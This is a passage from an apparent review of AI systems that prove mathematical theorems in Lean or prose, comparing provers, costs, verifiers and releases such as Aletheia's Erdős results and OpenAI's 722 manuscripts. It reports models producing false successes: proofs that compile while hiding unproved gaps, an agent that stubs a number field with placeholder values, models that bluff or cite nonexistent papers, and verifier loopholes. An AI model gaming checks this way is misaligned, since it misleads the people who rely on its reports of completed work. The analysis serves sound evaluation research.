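Moalla and colleagues doubt that developers need to prescribe how to split problems. Their h1 loop lets the model decide whether to state lemmas. They compared it with Goedel-Architect, which plans a graph of lemmas and assigns separate agents to prove them, using the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash for both. One long h1 attempt per problem solved 598 of 672 PutnamBench problems at an estimated $1.08 each. Goedel-Architect solved 597 at $1.47 each, using four attempts and starting from prose proofs.

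In the h1 study's comparison with more elaborate systems across 707 problems, the other system solved only two that h1 did not solve with the models tried in that comparison. The study did not include LEAP. LEAP has a large lead over Numina-Lean-Agent with the same Gemini model, but Numina-Lean-Agent is built on Claude Code, which did worse than h1 in the study's tests. So we know that sharing lemmas improves LEAP, but not whether LEAP's planning is better than an efficient loop with the same model and budget.

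### Aristotle's combination of planning and search

Harmonic's system uses the same kind of search as AlphaProof and adds a planner. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a design in which a language model first writes a proof in prose and reorganises it into lemmas with very short proofs. The model then translates the lemma statements into Lean and corrects them using Lean's error messages. A search program tries to prove the lemmas and then the theorem, with the proved lemmas available as facts. If the theorem remains unproved, the planner receives a list of the proved lemmas and revises the rest.

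The plan can contain mistakes and still be useful. In a draft for Problem 4 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point. Aristotle repaired the error during formalisation and kept the main idea.

Aristotle's search uses a model with over 200 billion parameters, compared with AlphaProof's 3 billion. The model can reason in prose before each step, and a step may contain several tactics as well as comments that it can read later. Its input also includes the steps that led to the current state, which makes it less likely to return to earlier states. The rest of the search is much like AlphaProof's, except that Aristotle merges equivalent proof states. This turns the search tree into a graph and prevents the system from exploring the same state twice.

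On hard problems, Harmonic retrains the model between rounds on the model's own attempts at the theorem and the lemmas. This resembles AlphaProof's test-time learning, except that the practice problems come from plans for the proof.

A separate engine, Yuclid, handles plane geometry outside Lean, following AlphaGeometry's approach. It is up to 500 times as fast as the original AlphaGeometry engine and can reason about squared lengths, so it can use Pythagoras' theorem directly. Without added points, it solved 17 of AlphaGeometry's 30 test problems, compared with 14 for the older engine. The complete system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, after people translated the statements.

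### Training a model for the loop

Another option is to keep the loop but train a model specifically to use it. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) argues that step-by-step provers consult Lean too often and whole-proof generators too rarely. Its prover submits one lemma at a time and, like the first Seed-Prover, can reuse any lemma Lean has accepted. It can also search Mathlib and run Python.

Reinforcement learning still rewards only complete proofs. The model's success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while its average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10. It learned to search more on problems that required it, averaging about ten searches per attempt on a set of graduate-level algebra problems but only one or two on Putnam problems.

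For harder theorems, one model writes a proof in prose, another turns it into a sketch, and the trained prover tries to prove each lemma in the sketch. The system splits a lemma further if the prover fails to prove it, and revises the sketch if the prover disproves it. The prover alone solved 359 PutnamBench problems, more than the 331 that the first Seed-Prover solved in its medium setting. The full workflow solved 580 of 660 and was allowed up to ten days on an Nvidia H20 chip per problem, compared with 18 days for the earlier system.

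*OProver* trains a smaller model for the simpler loop of writing and repairing whole proofs. In each round, the model also receives several correct proofs of similar theorems. Training alternates between proving theorems and learning from the results. New correct proofs go into the collection available to the model, successful repairs become training examples, and theorems it solves only sometimes become reinforcement learning problems.

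Removing the repair rounds from the 32-billion-parameter model lowered its PutnamBench score with 32 attempts from 11.3% to 7.0%. Removing the similar proofs as well lowered the score to 5.9%. The versions without repair also wrote fewer proofs, so part of the first drop comes from using less computation.

The systems divide the four jobs as follows:

| System | Propose | Choose what to pursue | Finish routine deductions | Check |
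|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | General model, as edits to a file | The same model | The same model, with solver tactics | Lean after each edit, then a separate validator |
| LEAP | General model, in prose and then in Lean | Depth-first search, with the model reviewing each split | The same model, with solver tactics | Lean on every proof and sketch |
| Aristotle | One model for lemmas, another for steps | Graph search with a learned estimate of difficulty; the planner revises the lemmas | Solver tactics in Lean, Yuclid in geometry | Lean, except in geometry |
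| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Models for prose and sketches, then the trained prover | A fixed workflow that splits lemmas it cannot prove | Trained prover, with solver tactics | Lean on each lemma and sketch |
| OProver | Trained model, as whole proofs | A fixed number of attempts and repair rounds | The same model, with solver tactics | Lean after every proof |

### Cost and variation between runs

An agent that can keep working may become very expensive. Some successful h1 attempts took up to 95 hours. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) presents an agent that repeatedly splits problems. With Claude Opus 4.7, it solved 10 of 23 graduate-level theorems, at about $118 per solved theorem according to Moalla and colleagues. *Beyond the Library* (2026) estimates Seed-Prover 1.5's budget on PutnamBench at about $168 per problem.

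These costs are falling quickly. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent loop with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheap open model with no special training in Lean. The loop proved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems for an average of $0.17 each, including failed attempts, at the model's lowest list prices.

The loop is cheap partly because providers charge little for stored text, which the model has already processed. At those prices, rereading 400,000 stored tokens costs as much as writing 2,000 new ones. Stored text made up 97% of the tokens in successful searches but 20% of the cost. If stored text cost ten times as much, the average cost per problem would rise to $0.45.

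Individual problems also varied a lot around the average. The median solved problem cost $0.08 and took about an hour, but the most expensive 1% cost at least 18 times as much. The first run proved 85.7% of the problems, and restarts from saved work raised the total to 99.7%. Of 24 problems from recent Olympiads and the 2025 Putnam competition, 5 had a proof after the first recorded run and 22 had one in the end. Reliable results on problems of this kind therefore require a budget for several runs.

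A system can also save money by choosing when to give up on a plan. In *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026) used earlier failures to estimate the cost of another attempt and its chance of success. Their system used these estimates to decide whether to continue or start again with different lemmas. On part of PutnamBench, this reduced costs by 28.2% on average without lowering performance.

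### Dependence on closed models

Many of the strongest agents use models that only their developers can run. The developer can change or withdraw such a model, and outsiders cannot check whether its training data included solutions to the test problems. Anyone can still recheck the finished Lean proof, but *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is different from being able to rerun the process that produced it.

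The results from Ganguly and colleagues largely answer this objection for competition problems. They used an open model and recorded all of its reasoning, whereas developers of closed models usually share at most a summary. Closed models still have a clear lead on harder mathematics. In h1, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43 FATE-X problems and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90, though DeepSeek had a smaller budget.

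The gap was even wider when *AIProver* (2026) tested systems on formalising research mathematics. Existing open models scored below 4%, Aristotle 18.4% and Claude Code 41.9%. However, the AIProver system, which adds training and a specialised workflow to the open model Leanstral 1.5, did better than every other system except Claude Code.

### Hiding the difficulty in one lemma

Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from the lemmas in a sketch, but not that the lemmas are easier to prove. A sketch with one unproved lemma that repeats the theorem would pass. An agent can therefore produce a long series of valid sketches without making progress.

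When Kung and colleagues removed LEAP's reviewer, the system failed in all eight attempts at Putnam problem A5, which the full system had solved within two. In one case, the model expanded the definitions in a goal and then put them back, producing a lemma identical to the original goal. The system accepted the lemma as a new step and kept repeating the same split.

The number of `sorry` placeholders left in a proof is a poor measure of progress, because one or two gaps can contain most of the work. *AutoformBench* (2026) examined 20 theorems that Claude Code proved and a simpler loop did not. In 18 cases, both followed the same mathematical plan, but the simpler loop stopped with only one or two gaps left. For Bézout's theorem, about the intersections of algebraic curves, it wrote 442 lines and left out the central algebraic argument. Claude Code's complete proof took 1,740 lines.

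Developers have responded by judging the quality of a split as well as its validity. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, the sketch model earns a reward only if it proposes at least three lemmas, Lean accepts the sketch, and a language model scores it highly enough. The scoring considers whether the lemmas are easier than the theorem, and one false lemma rules out the whole sketch. *Maestro* (2026) instructs its coordinating model to record structural mistakes, including a "reduction that recreated its kernel", where "kernel" means the hard part of the problem.

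These judgements can be wrong, and LEAP's test of its reviewer covers only one problem. But like any other bad proposal, a bad split only wastes computation. A split that leaves one very hard lemma isn't necessarily bad. In the polynomial example, nearly all the difficulty was in proving that k ≤ K, but the sketch already had the right K.

*Goedel-Architect* (2026) uses failures to improve the next plan. When an agent runs out of time on a lemma, it has to report whether the statement seems false or the proof is too hard. If the proof is too hard, the agent also has to propose smaller lemmas, which the planner can use to split the original lemma.

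## The case for proving in ordinary language first

In informal-first proving, a model works out the whole argument in ordinary mathematical language without using Lean, and formalisation comes later or not at all. OpenAI produced many of its mathematical results of 2026 this way. LEAP and Aristotle also begin with a proof in prose, but they translate it into Lean almost at once and depend on Lean's responses from then on.

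### Why leave Lean until the end

Most mathematics exists only in prose, including most of what language models have learned from. Prose also lets a model cite a published theorem and carry on, as a mathematician would. In Lean, the model can use that theorem only if Mathlib contains it or the model proves it first.

Formal proofs are also much longer. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent proof about divisibility that took about 62 lines in a research paper. Its Lean version needed roughly 84 statements, and one step that the original paper called "a routine calculation" became about 14 lemmas. A prover that writes all this while still looking for the main idea wastes most of the work whenever an idea fails.

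A model may also be much better at mathematics than at writing Lean. Kung and colleagues found that Gemini usually failed to turn even a correct prose proof into Lean. A test that required Gemini to find proofs in Lean would have missed most of the mathematics it could do.

The drawback of this approach is that nothing reliably checks the argument along the way. A model can criticise a prose proof, but Jiang and colleagues point out that its criticism is weaker evidence than a proof assistant's check. Informal-first systems therefore need another way to tell good proofs from bad ones.

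### DeepSeekMath-V2: training a model to grade proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek trained one model, the verifier, to grade prose proofs, and used its grades to train another, the generator, to write them. The verifier lists the faults in a proof and gives it a score: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall but has small errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Human experts scored the first set of proofs. If an expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier earns

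1 − |s′ − s|.

This leaves a loophole, because the verifier could correctly give a bad proof a score of 0 while pointing to faults that do not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a third model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults are real and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

The generator writes a proof and then grades it in the same format. Its reward is

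0.76 × (the proof's score) + 0.24 × (the quality of the self-assessment).

Suppose the verifier scores a proof 0. The generator's reward is 0 if it rated the proof perfect, and 0.24 if it scored the proof 0 too and described the flaw accurately. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The generator therefore gets a higher reward for reporting a flaw accurately than for rating a flawed proof perfect, and a much higher one for finding a complete proof.

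As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and experts could not grade enough new proofs. The team then had the verifier read each proof many times and counted a fault as real only if most follow-up checks confirmed it. On the hardest problems, the finished system keeps a pool of proofs, grades each one 64 times and revises the best, for up to 16 rounds.

All these rewards still come from learned models. If the verifier regularly misses a certain kind of error, training can make the generator more likely to produce it. Repeated grading helps catch errors the verifier misses occasionally, but is much less help with those it misses regularly.

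### Aletheia: generate, verify and revise

Gemini Deep Think, the Google system that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad with proofs written in prose, explores several ideas in parallel before it answers. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a system built on a later version of Deep Think. One component of Aletheia writes a solution, a second checks it for errors, and a third revises it. The cycle repeats until the second component approves the solution or the system reaches a set limit.

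All three components use Gemini, yet one can find errors another has just made. Feng and colleagues observed that the model notices more flaws when it reads a finished proof without the long reasoning that produced it. They suggest that training may encourage a model to guess or bluff, or that the earlier reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

Aletheia scored 95.1% on 30 difficult Olympiad-style problems, with human experts grading the answers. The July 2025 version of Deep Think had scored 65.7%. Aletheia answered 29 of the 30 and scored 98.3% on those. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, but over 82% of the answers it gave were correct. Feng and colleagues found it useful in their own research that Aletheia sometimes gives no answer, since every wrong proof wastes a mathematician's time.

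Research also requires a model to know the literature. Without internet access, the model sometimes cited papers that did not exist. After training with Google Search, it rarely did so, but it could still credit a real paper with a theorem the paper does not contain, as when it attributed a "classical result" about prime factors to a 1976 article. In Lean, a proof that cites a nonexistent theorem fails the check.

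Aletheia's best result at the time was a general formula for eigenweights, which are certain constants in arithmetic geometry. The mathematicians who had defined the problem had worked out some cases but not the general one. Aletheia found the formula without human help, using techniques from a field those mathematicians did not know well. A person then wrote the paper, because the team believes that only people can take responsibility for its contents.

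### 700 Erdős problems and 13 successes

Google DeepMind also ran Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aletheia first graded its own output, and human experts then helped judge the remaining candidates. Of the 200 candidate solutions marked correct or incorrect, 13 (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct", according to figures that Zhang and colleagues cite.

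These 13 successes amount to 6.5% of the graded candidates but only 1.9% of the problems. Neither figure is a success rate on open problems, because a problem listed as open may already have a solution. Problem 397, which Aletheia solved, turned out to be nearly identical to a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's Olympiad team. Feng and colleagues credit Aletheia with solving four open questions autonomously, or 0.6% of the 700. They rate the novelty of three of these solutions as negligible and that of the fourth, for problem 1051, as minor.

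The word "meaningfully" also matters, because a valid proof can fail to address the intended question, for instance by relying on a loophole in the wording that makes the problem trivial.

Aletheia's verifier could have been useful even though only a small share of the candidates were correct. Suppose a system writes proofs for 700 open problems and 20 of the proofs are right. A verifier that approves 90% of the correct proofs and 25% of the wrong ones will pass 18 correct proofs and 170 wrong ones, so fewer than one in ten approved proofs will be correct. The same verifier would look excellent on Olympiad problems, where most of the proofs it checks are right. Using a model to check prose proofs therefore works least well on hard open problems, where a reliable check would be most valuable.

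### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems that an internal version of its model Astra had found. According to the company's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model first found the arguments, using tokens that would cost about $2,000 in total at a public model's prices. People then worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model formalised the results afterwards.

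On 6 October, OpenAI published a much larger release of 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, which it calls families. The company said that most came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that this much computation costs $100 to $1,000.

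OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI presents 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. Because the model worked in prose, nobody had to state all 4,000 problems in Lean or write Lean code for failed attempts.

OpenAI says only that it is sharing formalisations of "many of the proofs" and will add more. Two other reports give similar counts of Lean proofs but different percentages, mainly because one counts manuscripts and the other counts families, which contain about two manuscripts on average. On 8 October, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported that 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%, had their main result checked in Lean. Two days later, Leech and colleagues reported complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 families, or about 156. Liu's *Notes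 on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes about half of the release as unverified, which roughly fits the count by family.

The best estimate for the first few days is therefore about 160 formalised results. Fully checking a result also means confirming that the formal statement matches the original problem, and on 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for the release. The match was easier to judge for some results than for others. One result shows that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the primes, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function.

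Readers had to check the remaining results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes a warning from the release that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

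A complete Lean proof could not have contained this error, because the kernel would have rejected the step. The withdrawals also show how quickly an error can spread when a model produces many papers that build on each other. Another manuscript in the release would, if correct, settle a version of Hilbert's tenth problem by showing that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. It depends on two other new results from the release, which were also unconfirmed on 10 October.

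Experts could not have read all 722 manuscripts in a day, so the three withdrawals do not show that the error rate was very low. OpenAI soon revised another fourteen manuscripts. Liu also describes OSVerify, a checking system in which one agent proposes possible errors and another tests whether they are real, much like DeepSeek's verifier and meta-verifier. It found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. This shows that OpenAI's model had missed errors another AI system could find, though the 11 theorems may still be true, since authors can often repair such mistakes.

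### The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out in the opposite order. The hypothesis, open since 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only Lean code and a four-page note.

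People and the model also shared the work differently. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge says that he chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Claude's attempts to write a readable version came to more than 250,000 pages, and the Lean version has about 17 million lines.

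The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the next day that the code proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Explaining the proof has taken much longer. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page guide with three AI systems, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, but it still rests on thirteen unproved hypotheses and takes some of its results from the Lean code. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the mathematician Maksym Radziwill objects that mathematics is about the question "why?", which the Lean proof "doesn't answer".

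A human proof released on the same day, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft, is also in prose. The number theorist Brian Conrad had studied it for months, but within hours of its release, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Prose makes an argument easier to understand, but one this long is hard to check in that form. Alpöge's proof therefore supports only part of the case for working in prose first, because mathematicians would probably still be arguing about it if Claude had not been able to formalise it.

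On 23 November, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture P ≠ NP. It means that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent of a matrix, which is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs. OpenAI's October release had included a much weaker, cubic bound for a related comparison of permanents and determinants, according to *OpenAI Math Collection*. Both November proofs have Lean versions, so mathematicians can study the ideas without first settling whether the result is correct.

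### LeanMarathon: from a paper to a graph of lemmas

Formalising a finished paper takes more than translation, because the paper leaves out steps and may contain mistakes. Zhang and colleagues built LeanMarathon to do this work with a team of AI agents, all based on GPT-5.5. They tested it on two papers about Erdős problems whose main ideas came partly from AI. One paper grew out of Aletheia's solution to problem 1051, and the other used a method suggested by the output of GPT-5.4 Pro.

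LeanMarathon turns a paper into a blueprint, a single Lean file that contains every definition, lemma and theorem. Each lemma has a formal statement, the same statement in prose, a short prose proof and a list of the lemmas it uses. The lemmas form a graph, with an arrow wherever one proof depends on another.

An example from the second paper shows what such a graph looks like. At one point the argument needs the inequality

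−ζ′(1 + u)/ζ(1 + u) ≤ log 2/(2^u − 1)

for u > 0, where ζ is the zeta function. Define η(s) = (1 − 2^(1−s)) · ζ(s), known as the eta function. Taking logarithms and differentiating at s = 1 + u gives

η′/η = log 2/(2^u − 1) + ζ′/ζ,

so the inequality holds exactly when η does not decrease. To prove that, write η(s) as the average value of 1/(1 + e^(−X)), where X is a random number from a Gamma distribution with shape s. Increasing s shifts X towards larger values, which makes the average larger. The paper covers this last argument in one sentence. Mathlib did not contain the facts it needs, so LeanMarathon added a lemma for each and proved them from the bottom up.

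One agent reads the paper and writes the blueprint, with `sorry` in place of every proof. A second compares the main theorems with target statements that people supplied, and any mismatch must be fixed before proving starts. Worker agents then work in parallel on lemmas whose dependencies already have proofs. Each worker first checks its statement for mistakes and looks for a counterexample. It may add small lemmas but cannot change the statement it has to prove. If it finds a fault, another agent consults the paper and repairs that part of the blueprint.

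An ordinary program controls every change to the shared file. It checks that the file compiles, that the dependencies in the prose match those in the Lean code, and that every lemma contributes to a later result. The last check stops agents from developing theory that the theorem does not need.

The system proved all seven target theorems with no `sorry` left:

| Run | Target theorems | New lemmas and theorems | Agent time | Cost |
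|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Graham paper (number 1051 and extensions) | 4 | 111 | 11.6 hours | $257 |
| Number 1196 | 1 | 44 | 11.5 hours | $189 |
| Numbers 164 and 1217 | 2 | 103 | 40.7 hours | $624 |

The times account for agents working in parallel and exclude waiting for the automatic checks. The total cost was about $1,070, or $153 per theorem. This is within the rough range that Leech and colleagues give for finding one of OpenAI's results, so formalisation can cost about as much as discovery. Harmonic's Aristotle ran for more than 40 hours on the first paper and more than 24 hours on number 1196, and left gaps in both.

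The work also uncovered a gap in the first paper. One step assumed that a_n ≥ e^n at a point where the paper's conditions allow a smaller value. A worker reported the problem, and the repair agent weakened a lemma so that the conclusion still followed. But most of the faults came from the formalisation. In the longest run, the repair agent attributed 26 problem areas to mistakes in the blueprint and 6 to gaps in the paper.

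An earlier version of LeanMarathon shows how such a project can go wrong. Its repair agent had no access to the paper, so it invented new theory whenever a worker got stuck. Workers were also allowed to give up on a lemma if they estimated that its proof would be too long, and they often did. After about twelve days the file had 12,910 lines and 26 uses of `sorry`, but none of the four main theorems of the Erdős–Graham paper. After both faults were corrected, the system finished the same paper in about three days.

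LeanMarathon still needs Mathlib to contain most of the background theory. Zhang and colleagues also tried LeanMarathon on OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. An OpenAI model had found the disproof in May 2026, and Liu reports that nine mathematicians verified it. The disproof relies on deep algebraic number theory, almost none of which is in Mathlib. The agents modelled a number field, one of the central objects in the proof, as a dummy record with placeholder values. The file compiled and passed the automatic checks, but it proved nothing real, and the run stalled when later steps needed properties that the dummy lacked.

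## Is step-by-step search better for the same compute?

The main argument for step-by-step search is that checking every tactic saves computation, because the model doesn't keep writing a proof that an early mistake has already spoiled.

Suppose a proof needs n tactics and a model gets each one right with probability 0.9. If the model writes the whole proof at once, the proof is correct with probability 0.9^n. The pass@k formula gives the chance that at least one of 32 such proofs is correct. In step-by-step search, Lean checks each tactic, and the model might get up to six tries at it. All six fail with probability 0.1^6, or one in a million.

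| Method | 20 tactics | 100 tactics |
|---|---|---|
| One whole proof | 12% | 0.003% |
| 32 whole proofs | 98% | 0.085% |
| Up to six checked tries per tactic | 99.998% | 99.99% |

The step-by-step prover needs about 111 tries on average to finish the longer proof. The whole-proof generator needs about 37,600 complete proofs.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that Lean immediately rejects every wrong tactic, but Lean rejects only illegal ones. For example, it accepts a step that reduces 2 ≤ 5 to the goals 2 ≤ 7 and 7 ≤ 5, although the second is false. Suppose that 90% of tactics are right, 8% are illegal and 2% are legal but lead to a dead end. A prover that takes the first legal tactic and never goes back will finish a 100-tactic proof only 11% of the time. A prover therefore needs to be able to return to earlier states, and a value estimate can help it decide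 when.

Provers often take legal steps that are useless. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small open prover modelled on AlphaProof. In a typical run, 18% of the prover's otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal already on the same path.

The calculation also treats errors as independent, but a model often repeats itself. At 32% of proof states, NanoProof's model generated duplicate tactics, which left it with fewer options to try. Whole proofs can share a mistake too. One problem in *VERITAS* asks for a proof that a number above 10 that is both a square and a cube must be at least 64. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small general model from Anthropic, wrote five proofs, and all five failed because `nlinarith` could not show that the cube root of a number below 64 is below 4. When attempts fail for the same reason, extra attempts help much less than the formula predicts.

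### The same model with and without search

Kripner and Straka call it an open question whether search with small models can compete with large language models at equal compute. The closest tests keep one model fixed and change how it works with Lean.

Kripner, Šustr and Straka (2025), in *LeanTree*, tested how much seeing the proof state helps Llemma-7B, an open mathematics model from 2023, on miniF2F. The model solved 9.6% of the problems by writing whole proofs. When it wrote one tactic at a time, it solved 5.3% without seeing the state and 18.4% with it. Both step-by-step versions had ten attempts of up to 25 tactics and could not backtrack. The gain therefore came from seeing the state, since writing one tactic at a time without it made the model worse. Llemma is much weaker than later provers that reason at length before they write Lean, so the gain may be smaller for them.

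*DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using the 7-billion-parameter model of the same name, at much larger budgets. The model writes whole proofs, either independently or within a tree search. In the search, Lean checks each proof, a program cuts it off at the first error, and the valid tactics become new nodes in the tree. The model can then continue from any node, with the proof state added as a comment, by writing the whole rest of the proof. The search has no learned value estimate and favours parts of the tree where recent attempts have reached new proof states.

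| Samples per problem | Independent proofs | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| 25,600 | 58.4% | 59.6% |
| 102,400 | 60.2% | 62.7% |

The scores are for miniF2F, and the largest gap is six of its 244 problems. Search made no difference at the smallest budget and helped more as the budget grew. At the largest budget, removing either the reward for new states or the proof state in the model's input lowered the score to 61.1%. Evidently, a tree of partial proofs gains little without a good way to choose where to continue, and Xin, Ren and colleagues suggest training a critic to judge incomplete proofs.

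*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) found larger gains with a different kind of search. The system searches over plans in ordinary language, such as using induction on n, instead of Lean proof states. In each round, it picks a promising plan, adds four possible next steps and has the prover write complete Lean proofs for each, without ever showing it Lean's error messages. It then chooses which plan to extend based on a critic's rating of the steps and the share of proofs that compile.

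With the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 and 32 proofs per problem, this search raised the miniF2F score from 82.4% with plain sampling to 84.2%. With 256 proofs, it raised the score from 84.7% to 87.1%. On PutnamBench, it solved 26 problems instead of 18 with 32 proofs per problem, and 36 instead of 22 with 128, so search with 32 proofs solved more problems than plain sampling with 128. It also used about a third fewer tokens for the same number of proofs, because the prover wrote less when it had a plan.

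The gain depended on using early results to choose later plans. When the system had to propose all 16 plan steps at once, it solved 81.7% of miniF2F, slightly less than plain sampling. Working in four rounds took about 1.5 times as long as working in one. These results are good evidence that searching helps, but not that checking every tactic does, because Lean checked only complete proofs.

### Successes that were not proofs

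Some of the successes in Vamshi and Yang's tests were false. On PutnamBench, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 sometimes used `apply?`, a tactic that suggests library theorems to the user and leaves the goal unproved. The resulting files compiled with no visible `sorry`, but Lean's list of axioms showed that they depended on `sorry`.

| Method | Proofs per problem | Apparent successes | False | Remaining |
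|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proofs | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Search over plans | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Independent proofs | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Search over plans | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Search still solved more problems after the audit, but its lead with 128 proofs shrank from 26 problems to 15. Vamshi and Yang do not blame the search for the false successes. At the larger budget, false successes made up 44% of the total for independent proofs and 43% for search. Even so, a search that rewards files for compiling could easily concentrate on a plan that produces false successes. The other provers in the study had none.

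LeanTree's developers had a similar problem with an old version of the program that connected their prover to Lean. It accepted 12 incorrect proofs, which Lean itself rejected.

### Keeping the part that works

*VERITAS* compares several kinds of feedback using two current general models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Every method starts with the same five whole-proof attempts at each miniF2F problem, then continues only with the problems that remain unsolved. The costs below are totals for this second phase across the whole benchmark.

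| Method | Haiku: solved | Haiku: cost | Luna: solved | Luna: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five whole proofs only | 175 | – | 149 | – |
| More whole proofs, with notes on earlier errors | 205 | $2.48 | 186 | $2.85 |
| One tactic at a time, with backtracking | 209 | $2.32 | 193 | $3.47 |
| Search over partial proofs | 212 | $0.77 | 202 | $1.36 |

Working one tactic at a time solved slightly more problems than rewriting whole proofs, but it cost less with only one of the models. VERITAS's own method did better than both for less than half the cost. It keeps the part of a failed proof that Lean accepted, and the model writes several complete endings from there. Like working one tactic at a time, this preserves correct work, but it needs only about an eighth as many model calls.

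Many failed proofs were also nearly correct. VERITAS tried standard solver tactics where the first five proofs had failed, before calling the model again. This alone completed 10 more proofs with Haiku and 17 with Luna. The compounding-error calculation counts such proofs as failures, even though a local repair that takes little compute can complete them.

The tests didn't include spending the same money on more whole proofs without feedback, so we can't tell how much of the improvement over the first five proofs came from the extra computation.

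### Whether search needs a value estimate

AlphaProof uses a learned value to judge proof states, but a simpler search can do without one. Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, used best-first search, which always expands the state with the highest score. The score comes from the probabilities p₁, …, p_L that the model gave to the L tactics leading to that state:

score = (log p₁ + … + log p_L) / L^α.

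Without the division, every extra tactic lowers the score, so the search neglects long proofs. With α = 0, a path of two tactics, each with probability 0.1, scores −4.61, and a path of ten tactics, each with probability 0.5, scores −6.93, so the search expands the short path first. With α = 0.5, the setting used in the main test, the scores are −3.26 and −2.19, so the search expands the long path first.

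Without a learned critic, BFS-Prover solved 70.8% of miniF2F, compared with 65.9% and 68.4% for two earlier systems that had one. But the systems used different models and training data, so we can learn little about critics from these scores. BFS-Prover's developers also argue that a critic doubles the number of model calls, but that does not double the computation. NanoProof, for instance, gets a value estimate from one pass through its network, whereas writing a tactic takes one pass per token.

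The successor, BFS-Prover-V2, solved 82.4% with 7 billion parameters and 86.1% with 32 billion, again without a critic. In *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search*, Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the progress to better training. Whenever the model stopped improving, they had it solve all its earlier problems again, then trained a fresh model on a selection of the new proofs, which were often shorter. When Gemini 2.5 Pro split the theorems into subgoals, the larger version reached 95.1%.

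In *REAP*, Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by setting the value of every state to zero and leaving the rest of their search unchanged. The number of miniF2F problems solved fell only from 195 to 193, and the average proof grew from 16.5 to 17.4 search steps. The learned value made proofs a little shorter on this benchmark but had almost no effect on how many the system found. It may matter more on problems that need deeper searches.

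### Reap: a small model with a large search

Reap runs a search like AlphaProof's with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Reaper-1. With 32 attempts at each problem, it solved 79.9% of miniF2F. A Kimina-Prover model of the same size, which writes whole proofs, solved 76.6%. Larger whole-proof models did better. The 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 84.6%, and the 4-billion-parameter Pythagoras-Prover solved 86.1%.

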